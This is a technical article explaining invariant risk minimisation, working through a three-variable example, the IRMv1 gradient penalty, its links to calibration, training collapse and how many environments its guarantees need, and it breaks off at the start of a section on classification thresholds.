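# Invariant risk minimisation: its penalties against spurious features and their use in other training objectives

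## Spurious features, training environments and invariant predictors

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training machine-learning models on data from several sources so that they also work on data from new sources. It searches for features of the input for which the same prediction rule is optimal in every source. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) because ordinary training uses any correlation that lowers the error on the training data, even if that correlation does not hold elsewhere.

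"Invariant Risk Minimization" uses the example of telling cows from camels in photographs. Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow standing on a beach. The optimisation worked correctly, since the network minimised its training error and the landscape was an easy way to do so.

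The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial recognition service labelled a cow in an Alpine meadow correctly, with 99% confidence, but found only water and sand in a picture of cows by the sea. The paper also measured the effect with wildlife cameras, which stay in one place, so the background hardly changes. The classifier misidentified 19% of the animals at the locations where it had been trained and 41% at new locations in the same region. Cropping the pictures to the animal, which removed most of the scenery, reduced the errors to 8% and 20%. The error rate at new locations was still more than twice the rate at the training locations, so the scenery can explain only part of the gap. The problem persists in larger models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language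 Models* (2026) attributes some of the objects that such models wrongly report in an image to backgrounds that usually accompany those objects, and *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) points out that the usual evaluations do not test for errors of this kind.

### Environments and worst-case risk

In a single set of photographs, nothing in the data distinguishes the landscape from the shape of the animal, because both predict the label. The difference shows only when one knows where the photographs come from. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on pasture and 90% in another's. The link between "green" and "cow" is strong in both countries but varies between them, while the link between the animal's shape and the label stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that the common practice of shuffling data destroys this information. The handwritten digits used to make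 MNIST, a standard test set, came from different writers under different conditions, and its makers shuffled them so that training and test data would look alike.

An *environment* is one of several data sources or conditions under which the same prediction task arises, each with its own distribution of inputs X and labels Y. A *spurious feature* is one whose correlation with the label changes from one environment to another. The *risk* of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

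R_e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with X and Y distributed as in e,

where ℓ is a loss such as the squared error. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), pools the training data from all environments and minimises the average loss. It often helps to split the predictor in two, f = w∘Φ. Here Φ is the *representation*, the features that the model computes from its input, and w is the final predictor that acts on them.

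The aim is a low worst-case risk,

R_OOD(f) = max R_e(f) over all e in E_all,

where OOD stands for out-of-distribution and E_all contains every environment in which the predictor might have to work. The training environments E_tr are a small part of that set. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the example of data from ten countries, with all the other countries of the world making up the rest of E_all. Everything then depends on how the unseen environments may differ from the seen ones, since without some restriction no method could prepare for them.

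### An example with three variables

Arjovsky and colleagues work with a model small enough to solve by hand. Let s be a variance that differs between environments, and let

- X₁ be Gaussian with mean zero and variance s,
- Y = X₁ + Gaussian noise of variance s,
- X₂ = Y + Gaussian noise of variance 1.

The task is to predict Y from X₁, which is a cause of Y, and X₂, which is an effect of Y. The two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20.

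The least-squares coefficients follow from the variances and covariances. Y has variance 2s and X₂ has variance 2s + 1. The covariance of X₁ with Y is s, that of X₂ with Y is 2s, and that of X₁ with X₂ is s. Regressing on X₁ alone gives s/s = 1. Regressing on X₂ alone gives 2s/(2s + 1), which is s/(s + ½). With both variables the coefficients a₁ and a₂ solve

s·a₁ + s·a₂ = s and s·a₁ + (2s + 1)·a₂ = 2s.

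The first equation gives a₁ + a₂ = 1. Substituting this into the second leaves (s + 1)·a₂ = s, so a₂ = s/(s + 1) and a₁ = 1/(s + 1).

| Regression on | Coefficients | s = 10 | s = 20 | Mean squared error at s = 10 and s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | s/(s + ½) | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/(s + 1) and s/(s + 1) | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 and 0.952 |

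Only the regression on X₁ alone has a coefficient that does not depend on the environment. Adding X₂ makes the coefficient of X₁ vary as well, so stability is a property of the whole set of features in use, not of each feature separately. The table also shows that, on the training data, the stable regression has more than ten times the squared error of the regression on both variables.

The benefit of using X₁ alone appears outside the training data. Here E_all contains every environment produced by changing the equations of X₁ and X₂ and by varying the noise of Y within a finite range. In an environment that fixes X₂ at a million, any linear rule that puts weight on X₂ makes a very large error. Since X₂ could be larger still, Ŷ = X₁ is the only linear rule with finite worst-case risk.

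### Why existing methods miss the stable rule

Pooling the data is the clearest failure. All the variances and covariances are linear in s, so an equal mixture of the two environments has the same least-squares solution as a single environment with s = 15. ERM therefore assigns weights of 0.0625 to X₁ and 0.9375 to X₂. In a new environment with s = 0.1, this rule has a squared error of about 0.88, compared with 0.1 for the stable rule.

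One might hope to do better by minimising the risk in the worst training environment instead of the average. The risk of a rule with weights a₁ and a₂ is

s·[(1 − a₁ − a₂)² + (1 − a₂)²] + a₂²,

which grows with s. The worst training environment is thus always s = 20, and the method returns the regression for s = 20, with even more weight on X₂ than ERM gives it. Some versions subtract a baseline from each risk, so that a noisy environment does not dominate. With the variance of Y as the baseline, s = 10 becomes the hard case and the weight on X₂ is 0.909. Arjovsky and colleagues prove the general point: under standard regularity conditions, a solution of this robust problem is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. In the example every such average behaves like one value of s between 10 and 20, and none of these values brings the weight on X₂ anywhere near zero.

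Methods from domain adaptation, the study of how to carry a model over from one data source to another, often look for a representation whose distribution is the same in every environment. But the variance of X₁ is itself 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so this requirement rules out the very feature that one wants to keep. In fact it rules out every linear combination of X₁ and X₂ except zero. The requirement can do harm in classification too. Suppose that half the examples in the source are positive and nine tenths in the target. A classifier that is accurate in the source and has to produce the same share of positives in both can be right at most 60% of the time in the target. (Arjovsky and colleagues put the ceiling at 20%, which seems to be a slip: half of all cases can be correctly called positive and a further tenth correctly called negative.)

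*Invariant causal prediction* comes closest, and IRM developed from it. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) test, for each subset of the input variables, whether the regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and residual distribution in every environment. Their method returns the variables common to all the subsets that pass. In the example, the regression on the right subset, X₁ alone, has the same coefficient in both environments, but its residual variance is 10 in one and 20 in the other, so the subset fails the test. Every other subset also fails, given enough data, and the method returns the empty set.

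The outcome is worse with little data. At a hundred observations per environment, a test will usually detect the doubled residual variance of X₁ and miss the difference of two or three per cent in the regression on X₂. The surviving subsets are then X₂ alone and the pair, so their intersection is X₂, the effect. Peters and colleagues explicitly assume that the noise in Y has the same distribution in every environment, so this result does not contradict their theorems. They also sketch an extension for cases where a few environments violate the assumption. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) still makes this assumption by requiring equal coefficients and equal residual risk, so its method would also reject X₁ here.

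Invariant causal prediction is also hard to apply to images. It selects from the given variables and, in the worst case, has to test every subset of them. An image has far too many pixels for that, and no individual pixel is a cause of the label "cow", so the features have to be learned.

### Invariant predictors

IRM keeps the idea of comparing regressions across environments, drops the demand on the residuals and applies the comparison to a learned representation. A representation Φ *elicits an invariant predictor* w∘Φ across a set of environments if the same final predictor w is optimal in all of them:

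w minimises R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all functions w̄, for every environment e.

For the usual losses this has a more intuitive form. Φ satisfies the definition exactly when, for any two environments e and e′,

E_e[Y | Φ(X) = h] = E_e′[Y | Φ(X) = h]

for every value h that occurs in both. In words, the expected label given the representation is the same everywhere. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, write out the proof. Since w may be any function, one can choose its value at each h separately, and the best choice is the one that minimises the expected loss among the examples with Φ(X) = h. For the squared loss that is the conditional mean m of Y. For the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two classes coded −1 and 1, it is log[(1 + m)/(1 − m)], and each value of m gives a different result. In both cases one w can be optimal in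 two environments only if the conditional means agree, and if they agree, the w that they define is optimal in both.

The proof relies on w being unrestricted, which matters later when w becomes linear. The condition also imposes no constraint at values of h that occur in only one environment, which matters when environments barely overlap.

The condition constrains only the mean of Y, unlike invariant causal prediction. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) also draws this distinction. In the example, X₁ meets the condition because the expected value of Y given X₁ = h is h in both environments, however noisy Y is. X₂ does not, because the expected value of Y given X₂ = h is 0.952h in one environment and 0.976h in the other.

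An invariant representation can, however, be useless for prediction. One that maps every input to the same constant satisfies the definition if the average label is the same in every environment. In the example that average is zero, so the constant prediction zero is invariant, with squared errors of 20 and 40. The combination X₂ − 2X₁ is also invariant. It has zero covariance with Y for every value of s and, because all the variables are Gaussian, carries no information about Y. Kamath and colleagues find a similar case with two binary inputs, whose product is invariant and uninformative. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) finds many such directions in its own construction and has to score candidates on predictive power as well as invariance to exclude them.

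IRM accordingly asks for both. It minimises the total risk over the training environments, but only among invariant predictors:

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w minimising R_e(w̄∘Φ) for every e in E_tr.

In the example, the constraint excludes predictors that rely on X₂. Minimising the total risk then selects X₁, with a risk of 30, over the constant predictor, with a risk of 60. Because each constraint contains its own optimisation problem, the practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty on a gradient.

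### What invariance has to do with causation

In the example, the stable feature was the cause of Y and the unstable one was its effect, for a reason that applies more generally. In a *structural equation model*, each variable is a function of its direct causes, called its parents, and independent noise. An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations, and each intervention produces an environment. If no intervention changes the equation for Y, the distribution of Y given its parents stays the same, because that equation alone determines it. Bühlmann traces this step from causes to invariance back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

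Inferring causes from observed invariance is harder than the reverse, as the useless invariants above suggest. Peters and colleagues do it by intersecting all the subsets of variables that pass their invariance test. If the true parents satisfy the invariance assumption and each test has error rate α, then with probability at least 1 − α the method returns only true parents, though it may return few of them. With a single environment, even the empty set of variables is invariant, so the method identifies no causes. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that are identifiable in principle.

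Arjovsky and colleagues widen the class of permitted interventions. An intervention is valid if the causal graph still has no cycles, the expected value of Y given its parents does not change, and the variance of Y given its parents stays within a finite range. They state that three properties of a predictor are equivalent over the set of all environments that valid interventions can produce: it is invariant, it has the lowest worst-case risk, and it uses only the direct causes of Y. Intuitively, if an intervention can set a variable that does not cause Y to a million or any larger value, then putting any weight on that variable can make the predictor's error arbitrarily large.

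But the result covers all valid interventions, including arbitrarily strong ones. If s always stayed between 10 and 20 and the equation for X₂ did not change, the regression on both variables would still predict much better than the causal rule. Whether IRM is worth this loss of accuracy therefore depends on a judgement about future environments that the training data cannot settle.

A variable that does not cause the target can still improve prediction when one of the causes is hidden. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, consider a target Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, where C₁ is unobserved but a variable X = C₁ − C₂ + noise gives indirect evidence of it. All the causes and noise terms have variance one. The causal rule, which predicts Y from C₂ alone, has a squared error of 2, and adding X lowers the error to 1.5. If X then gains extra noise of variance δ², the error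 of the rule that uses both variables rises to 1.5 + δ²/4, so the causal rule is more accurate once δ² exceeds 2. The causal rule is not invariant here either, because a shift in the mean of C₁ changes the expected value of Y given C₂, even though the equation for Y has not changed.

The direction of causation between input and label also matters. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that labelling photographs is a causal task, since annotators look at the pixels and then produce the label. When the label generates the input, as a film's genre shapes its plot summary, the stable quantity is the distribution of inputs given the label. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given the input then also depends on how common the label is. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, show that if class proportions change between environments, the invariance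 constraint conflicts with the best predictor in each environment, even if the distribution of text within each genre stays the same. They held the proportions fixed in their film-genre experiments and restrict their conclusions about such tasks to that case.

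## How the invariance condition becomes a gradient penalty

IRM minimises the total training risk over invariant predictors only, which makes it an optimisation problem on two levels. The outer problem chooses a representation Φ and a final predictor w. The constraints require w to solve an inner problem in each training environment, which is to find the best final predictor for Φ. Checking a single candidate Φ therefore means training a separate final predictor in every environment, and any change to Φ changes all of these inner problems. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, also requires a quantity that varies smoothly with the network's weights, whereas a constraint either holds or fails. Arjovsky and colleagues make the problem suitable for gradient descent by replacing each constraint with a penalty equal to the square of a single derivative.

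### Measuring how far a final predictor is from optimal

They begin by allowing violations of the constraints at a price. The new objective is

Σ [R_e(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e)],

where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e and the penalty weight λ ≥ 0 sets the price. The difficulty lies in choosing D.

For a linear final predictor and the squared error, the optimal w in each environment has a closed form:

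w_e = E_e[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ]⁻¹ E_e[Φ(X)Y].

The squared distance ‖w − w_e‖², the obvious choice for D, fails even in the three-variable example, where X₁ is the cause of Y, X₂ is its effect and the variance s differs between environments. Let the representation be Φ = (X₁, cX₂) and let w = (1, 0). The prediction is X₁ for every value of c, and c only determines whether the final predictor can use X₂. When c is zero, w is optimal in every environment, but when c is not zero, a final predictor that used X₂ would do better. A useful penalty should therefore fall smoothly to zero as c approaches zero.

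The distance does the opposite. Least squares compensates for a small c with a large coefficient, so that w_e = (1/(s + 1), s/((s + 1)c)) and

‖w − w_e‖² = (s/(s + 1))²·(1 + 1/c²).

This grows without limit as c approaches zero, then drops to zero at c = 0 itself. Gradient descent would push c away from the value it should find. Arjovsky and colleagues report that even severe regularisation of the regression does not cure the problem. (They also write that the distance approaches zero for very large c. By the formula above, only the part that comes from X₂ vanishes, and (s/(s + 1))² remains.)

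The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, so they remove it. The optimal w satisfies the *normal equations* E_e[ΦΦᵀ]w = E_e[ΦY], and one can measure how badly a given w violates them:

D_lin(w, Φ, e) = ‖E_e[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ]w − E_e[Φ(X)Y]‖².

In the example, the two sides are (s, cs) and (s, 2cs), so D_lin = c²s². For s = 10, the two measures compare as follows.

| c | Squared distance to w_e | Violation of the normal equations |
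|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The violation is the squared length of E_e[ΦΦᵀ]w − E_e[ΦY], which is the gradient of half the mean squared error with respect to w. It is a polynomial in Φ and w, and it is zero exactly when w is optimal.

### Why the final predictor can stay fixed

D_lin can be reduced without making the model more invariant. Multiplying the representation by a number γ and dividing the final predictor by γ leaves the predictions, and therefore the risk, unchanged, but it multiplies D_lin by γ². With γ = 0.01, the penalty falls to a ten-thousandth of its value. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) calls this a scaling ambiguity.

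It arises because Φ and w together have more freedom than the predictor needs. For any invertible map Ψ,

w∘Φ = (w∘Ψ⁻¹)∘(Ψ∘Φ),

so one can give the final predictor any non-zero value and adjust the representation to match. Arjovsky and colleagues use this freedom to close the loophole. They fix w at a value w̃ and train only Φ. The task is now to find a representation for which this particular w̃ is optimal in every environment. As λ tends to infinity, the solutions tend to those of IRM with a linear final predictor.

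A permissible choice is w̃ = (1, 0, …, 0), which ignores every component of the representation except the first. That looks far too restrictive. Their Theorem 4 explains why it is not, in the case where the representation is linear too. Let Φ be a matrix and let v = Φᵀw be the weight vector of the complete predictor. Suppose that each R_e is a convex, differentiable function of v. Then some Φ and w exist with v = Φᵀw and w optimal in every environment if and only if

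vᵀ∇R_e(v) = 0 for every e.

If w is optimal in environment e, the derivative of the risk with respect to w is zero. By the chain rule, this derivative is Φ∇R_e(v), so vᵀ∇R_e(v) = wᵀΦ∇R_e(v) = 0. Conversely, if v is orthogonal to the gradients of all environments, we can choose a Φ that maps all these gradients to zero and whose null space is orthogonal to v. Then v = Φᵀw for some w, and Φ∇R_e(v) = 0 in every environment. Because the risk is convex, this w is optimal in all of them.

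The theorem replaces a search over pairs (Φ, w) with a condition on v alone. vᵀ∇R_e(v) is the derivative of R_e(t·v) with respect to t at t = 1, so the condition holds when scaling the predictor slightly up or down would not lower the risk in any environment. A one-row Φ and the fixed scalar w̃ = 1 are enough to express this condition.

In the three-variable example with half the squared error as the loss, the rule Ŷ = X₁ has v = (1, 0) and gradient (0, −s). The gradient is not zero, since moving weight to X₂ would lower the risk, but it is orthogonal to v. The matrices Φ that the theorem allows must discard the direction of these gradients, which is the X₂ axis, and keep X₁. The condition also excludes almost everything else. For weights a₁ and a₂ it reads

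s·(a₁² + 2a₁a₂ + 2a₂² − a₁ − 2a₂) + a₂² = 0.

If this holds for both s = 10 and s = 20, the bracket and a₂² must each be zero. Only Ŷ = X₁ and the constant Ŷ = 0 satisfy both conditions.

Kamath and colleagues extend the reduction to representations of any form, for the squared and logistic losses. With these losses, a scalar final predictor admits the same complete predictors as a linear one of any dimension. These include every predictor that is invariant in the original sense, with w unrestricted, but can also include others.

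### The IRMv1 objective

What remains is to move beyond the squared error. Since the violation of the normal equations is a gradient, one can write it for any differentiable loss, and the practical version of IRM is

minimise Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ·(∂R_e(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)²] over Φ.

Here Φ is the complete predictor and w is a dummy multiplier that always equals 1. If the model has several outputs, the same w multiplies all of them. The trained network's last layer is part of Φ, and Grunenwald and colleagues caution against confusing that layer's weights with the dummy scalar. The objective no longer contains inner optimisation problems, and each environment adds one derivative to it.

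For fixed Φ and a convex loss, the risk R_e(w·Φ) is convex in w, so a zero derivative at w = 1 means that 1 is the best multiplier in that environment. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) notes that, under this convexity assumption, the constraints are satisfied exactly when the penalty is zero. With a finite λ, however, IRMv1 only discourages violations, so Kamath and colleagues treat it as a softened form of the scalar problem, which would still have two levels of optimisation if the constraints were exact.

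Suppose a model in the three-variable example uses X₂ alone and fits its slope on the pooled data. The slope is 60/62, or about 0.968. For a rule Φ = bX₂ and half the squared error,

∂R_e(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1 is b·(b·(2s + 1) − 2s).

With b = 60/62 this gives about +0.31 at s = 10 and −0.31 at s = 20. The slope is too steep in the first environment, where the best value is 0.952, and too shallow in the second, where the best value is 0.976. The two derivatives add up to zero because this slope minimises the pooled risk, so ordinary training leaves it unchanged. IRMv1 squares each derivative before adding, so they cannot cancel, and the summed penalty is about 0.195. For the rule Φ = X₁ the derivative is s − s = 0 in both environments, so the penalty is zero.

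When the derivative is estimated from a small random batch of data, its square is too large on average by the variance of the noise. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this bias by drawing two independent batches from each environment and multiplying their derivatives. Because the two batches' errors are independent, the expected product equals the true squared derivative. Their sample program shuffles the examples, splits the losses into those at even and odd positions, and multiplies the average derivatives of the two groups.

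In the example, the derivative for a single data point under the rule Ŷ = X₁ has mean zero and variance s². Without the correction, squaring the derivative over batches of 100 would give an average penalty of 1 at s = 10 and 4 at s = 20, a total of 5 for a rule whose true penalty is zero. The same calculation for the pooled rule on X₂ gives about 0.76. The uncorrected estimate would therefore penalise the stable rule more than six times as heavily as the unstable one, only because the stable rule's errors are noisier.

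### Cross-entropy and calibration

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy. The model computes a score, or *logit*, z_k for each class k, and the probability p_k is proportional to exp(z_k). After multiplication of all the logits by w, the loss on an example with true label y is

ℓ(w) = log Σ_k exp(w·z_k) − w·z_y.

The derivative of the first term is Σ_k p_k z_k, the average logit under the model's own probabilities, and that of the second is z_y. At w = 1 the penalty for environment e is therefore

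(E_e[Σ_k p_k z_k − z_y])²,

which is the squared difference between the model's expected logit and the logit of the true label, averaged over the data. The second derivative of ℓ is the variance of the logits under the model's probabilities. It is never negative, so the loss is convex in w.

These formulas are well known in work on calibration, the agreement of predicted probabilities with actual frequencies. *Temperature scaling* corrects a finished classifier's confidence by multiplying all its logits by one number, chosen to minimise the cross-entropy on fresh data. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) derives the same derivative for that multiplier. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes the resulting condition, that the average logit of the true class equals the average weighted logit. A zero IRMv1 penalty in an environment thus means that temperature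 scaling on data from that environment would leave the model unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 tested calibration using the hypothesis that the best multiplier is 1. If the best multiplier is below 1, the predicted probabilities vary too much, and if it is above 1, they vary too little.

The cows and camels show how this detects a spurious feature. Suppose that the two animals are equally common, and that the background matches the animal in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's. A model that uses only the background, trained on an equal mixture of pictures from the two countries, will assign a probability of 85% to the animal that matches the background. Its logit for "cow" is therefore 1.73 on a cow background and −1.73 on a camel background. With two classes the derivative is the average of (p − y)·z, where z is the logit,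 p is the predicted probability of "cow", and y is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel. It is 1.73·(0.85 − 0.80) = 0.087 in the first country and −0.087 in the second. The signs differ because the model is overconfident in the first country and underconfident in the second, so no single level of confidence is right for both.

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, show that a classifier calibrated in every training environment is also invariant across them, and that any invariant classifier becomes calibrated in all of them after a suitable transformation of its outputs. Calibration here means that, for each value of q, a share q of the cases to which the model assigns probability q are positive. The IRMv1 penalty depends only on an average of the gaps between predicted probabilities and true frequencies, weighted by the model's logits, so it can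 be zero for a miscalibrated model. Suppose a model gives half of its examples a probability of 70% and the other half 90%, which correspond to logits of 0.85 and 2.20, while the true frequencies are about 83% and 85%. The first group contributes 0.85·(0.70 − 0.83) to the derivative in the penalty and the second 2.20·(0.90 − 0.85). These cancel, so the penalty is zero although both probabilities are wrong. In a problem with two binary features, Wald and colleagues plot the classifiers with zero penalty in a single environment and find that they form curves, whereas the calibrated classifiers are isolated points.

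### One derivative and the full gradient

The IRMv1 penalty uses the derivative of the risk with respect to w alone, not the gradient with respect to all the model's weights. If the last layer computes the logits as a matrix W times the features, multiplying the logits by w is the same as multiplying W by w. The derivative in w is then the sum of each entry of W times the derivative of the risk with respect to that entry. This sum is zero whenever the full gradient is zero, but it can also be zero when the gradient is not. For example, the rule Ŷ = X₁ has gradients of (0, −10) and (0, −20) in the two environments but zero penalty in both.

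A penalty on the full gradient would rule out the desired solution. It is zero only if the same weights are at least locally optimal in every environment. No such weights exist in the three-variable example, because the best pair differs between the two environments. IRMv1 allows Ŷ = X₁ because its penalty can be zero even when the model ignores a feature that would lower the training risk.

The distinction also affects training. Let C_e be the derivative of the risk in environment e with respect to the multiplier. The penalty for that environment adds 2λ·C_e·∇C_e to the gradient in the weights, so it has no effect when C_e is zero, even if the risk there could still fall a lot. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) analyses a small convolutional network. It interprets the effect of C_e as a changing re-weighting of the ordinary training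 gradient and tracks C_e in simulations.

### The penalty weight

At λ = 0, IRMv1 is ordinary training, and as λ tends to infinity, the penalty becomes a constraint. The λ required depends on the problem, and it is surprisingly large in the three-variable example. With half the squared error as the loss, minimising the IRMv1 objective over both weights in that example gives these solutions.

| λ | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ |
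|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

Near the rule Ŷ = X₁, the model can add a small weight a₂ on X₂ and adjust the weight on X₁ so that the penalty rises by only about 0.2·a₂⁴, while the risk falls roughly in proportion to a₂. Some weight on X₂ therefore lowers the total objective at every finite λ, and a tenfold increase in λ only about halves that weight. This is partly because the two environments' slopes on X₂ differ by less than 3%. In their sample program for this model, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the risk by 0.00001 and leave the penalty unscaled, which is equivalent to λ = 100,000.

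Values of λ from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the scale of the loss. Doubling the loss doubles the risk but quadruples the penalty, so the same λ gives the penalty twice as much weight relative to the risk with the squared error as with half of it. Grunenwald and colleagues searched values between 50 and 125 for their text classifiers. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) chose among values from 10,000 to 100,000 for coloured digits, and the feature-learning simulations used 100 million to represent heavy regularisation.

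### Non-convexity and collapse

A large λ makes the optimisation harder. Although the risk is convex in the dummy multiplier, the penalty is not convex in the model's weights. For a linear model with the squared error, the weights that satisfy the condition in one environment form an ellipsoid through the origin. Arjovsky and colleagues show that the intersection of several such ellipsoids can consist of separate pieces, one of which contains the all-zero predictor. The result of training then depends on the initial weights.

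The one-parameter rule Ŷ = aX₁ makes this concrete. The derivative with respect to the multiplier is s·(a² − a), and the IRMv1 objective for the two environments is

15·(1 − a)² + 15 + 500λ·(a² − a)².

The penalty is zero at a = 0 and a = 1, and rises and falls between them. The objective is lowest at a = 1 for every λ, so its global minimum is the useful rule. But once λ exceeds 0.24, a second minimum appears near zero. At λ = 1, gradient descent from any positive starting point below about 0.47 ends at a = 0.03, where the model's predictions are close to zero. Larger values of λ move this minimum closer to zero. If X₂ is also available, the point near zero is no longer a minimum, because the model can move away from it by giving the two variables weights of opposite sign. A neural network has many more directions to move in, but it can still get stuck.

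*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the coloured-digit experiment of Arjovsky and colleagues, names this collapse as the most common failure. In that experiment, the colour of a digit predicts its label during training, and the correlation reverses in the test environment. When the penalty weight was too high, the network converged to the same output for every input, and accuracy stayed at 50% in all environments. The paper explains that any final predictor is optimal for a constant representation. Strictly, this is true only of a constant output of zero, which makes the derivative vanish whatever the labels are. Any other constant output must match the class proportions for the derivative to vanish. Arjovsky and colleagues had also discussed the zero representation and expected the risk term to exclude it. The risk term does prevent the zero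 representation from being the best solution, but it does not guarantee that training will escape from it.

With cross-entropy, the penalty can also approach zero when the model is very confident in the correct answer. For a single example with two classes, let m be the logit in favour of the true class. The derivative of the loss with respect to the multiplier has size m/(1 + eᵐ). This is zero when the model is undecided, peaks at 0.28 when m ≈ 1.28, and falls back towards zero as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) writes the gradient of the IRMv1 objective for one example as the ordinary gradient times a coefficient. With a large λ, this coefficient can turn negative, and the update then raises the loss on that example. With the formula above, this starts at λ ≈ 3.8, for examples that the model classifies correctly with little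 confidence. According to the paper, a large λ keeps the predicted probabilities away from the extremes, and examples may alternate between descent and ascent. In training, the penalty squares the average derivative over an environment, so examples can also offset each other.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that when a model fits its training data perfectly, the cross-entropy keeps falling as the multiplier grows, so no finite multiplier is optimal. The derivative is never exactly zero, but it tends to zero as the logits increase. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) shows that the IRMv1 penalty approaches zero as the margin grows for linear models on linearly separable data. It also cites earlier proofs that the penalty cannot distinguish between solutions with zero loss. A large network may therefore satisfy the invariance condition by memorising the training examples, including any spurious features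 they contain.

The usual remedy for collapse is to start with ordinary training and add the penalty later. In the one-parameter example, ordinary training brings a to 1, where a large λ does no harm. Like the original experiments, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* imposes the large weight only after 190 steps, out of 1,000 in its own runs. The independent implementation raised the weight gradually from zero and reached more than 70% accuracy in training and 60% in the test environment, although some random seeds still gave unstable runs. When the weight was too low, the results resembled those of ordinary training, with over 80% accuracy in training and about 10% in the test environment. The implementation's author decided when to stop by looking at accuracy in all environments, including the test environment, after finding no principled rule that used only the training environments.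 The 60% figure therefore probably overstates the accuracy the method would reach in an environment that played no part in training.

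## How many environments the guarantees need

A predictor with zero penalty in every training environment may not be invariant in new ones. Whether it is depends on how many training environments there are and how they differ. The idea is to count degrees of freedom. Each environment adds an equation that an invariant predictor must satisfy, and with enough independent equations, only predictors that ignore the spurious features remain.

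### The guarantee for linear regression

Arjovsky and colleagues formalise this idea for linear regression in their Theorem 9. The label is Y = γ·Z₁ + ε, where Z₁ contains the causal variables and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. The model receives only X, a linear mixture of Z₁ and other variables Z₂. Z₂ may correlate with the noise, and this correlation may change between environments. Some linear map must recover Z₁ from X. The theorem does not require Gaussian data or a causal graph.

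Let X have d dimensions and let the representation Φ have rank r, which means that it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs. If a final predictor on top of Φ is optimal in more than

d − r + d/r

training environments, and these lie in *linear general position*, then it is optimal in every environment of this kind.

The proof is short. Let v be the weight vector of the complete predictor and v* that of the rule that uses only Z₁. For each environment, define

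q_e = E_e[XXᵀ](v − v*) − E_e[Xε],

which is the gradient of half the mean squared error at v. If the final predictor is optimal in environment e, Φ maps q_e to zero. A matrix of rank r maps only a subspace of d − r dimensions to zero. General position means that, for every v other than v*, the vectors q_e span more than d − r dimensions. They cannot all fit into that subspace, so v must equal v*.

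The general position assumption thus contains most of what the proof needs, and showing that it is reasonable is the harder task. Another theorem states that, with enough environments, the set of covariance matrices that violate it has measure zero, so matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost surely satisfy it.

For ten input dimensions, the requirement is as follows.

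| Rank of Φ | d − r + d/r | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 | 13 | 14 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |

High-rank representations need fewer environments, which Arjovsky and colleagues find encouraging because such representations also destroy less information. The last row is of little use, though, because a representation of rank 10 discards nothing, and if Z₂ correlates with the noise, no such representation satisfies the constraints in general position.

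Having many environments does not ensure general position. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so the second half adds no new equation. The three-variable example, in which X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂ and only the variance s changes, also violates the condition. For the constant rule v = 0, the vector q_e is −(s, 2s), which lies on the same line for every s, whereas the theorem requires two dimensions when r = 1. The violation comes from the useless invariant X₂ − 2X₁, which can serve as a representation with a coefficient of zero. The risk term rules out this representation, so IRM still finds Ŷ = X₁ from two environments, but the theorem does not explain this success. The measure-zero result does not explain it either, because environments that differ in a single number are far from a random draw of covariance matrices.

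The theorem does not cover cases with fewer environments, and it assumes exact expectations, in effect unlimited data. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski add in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that nothing connects the rank r to the objective, so one cannot tell in advance which row of the table applies. For non-linear representations, Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to define a similar general position but could not prove that it holds almost everywhere. They call their count of required environments pessimistic, since two were often enough in their experiments.

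### A sharp threshold in classification

Rosenfeld and colleagues supply the missing lower bound, for a classification model. The label y is 1 or −1, with fixed probabilities. Two groups of hidden features depend on it:

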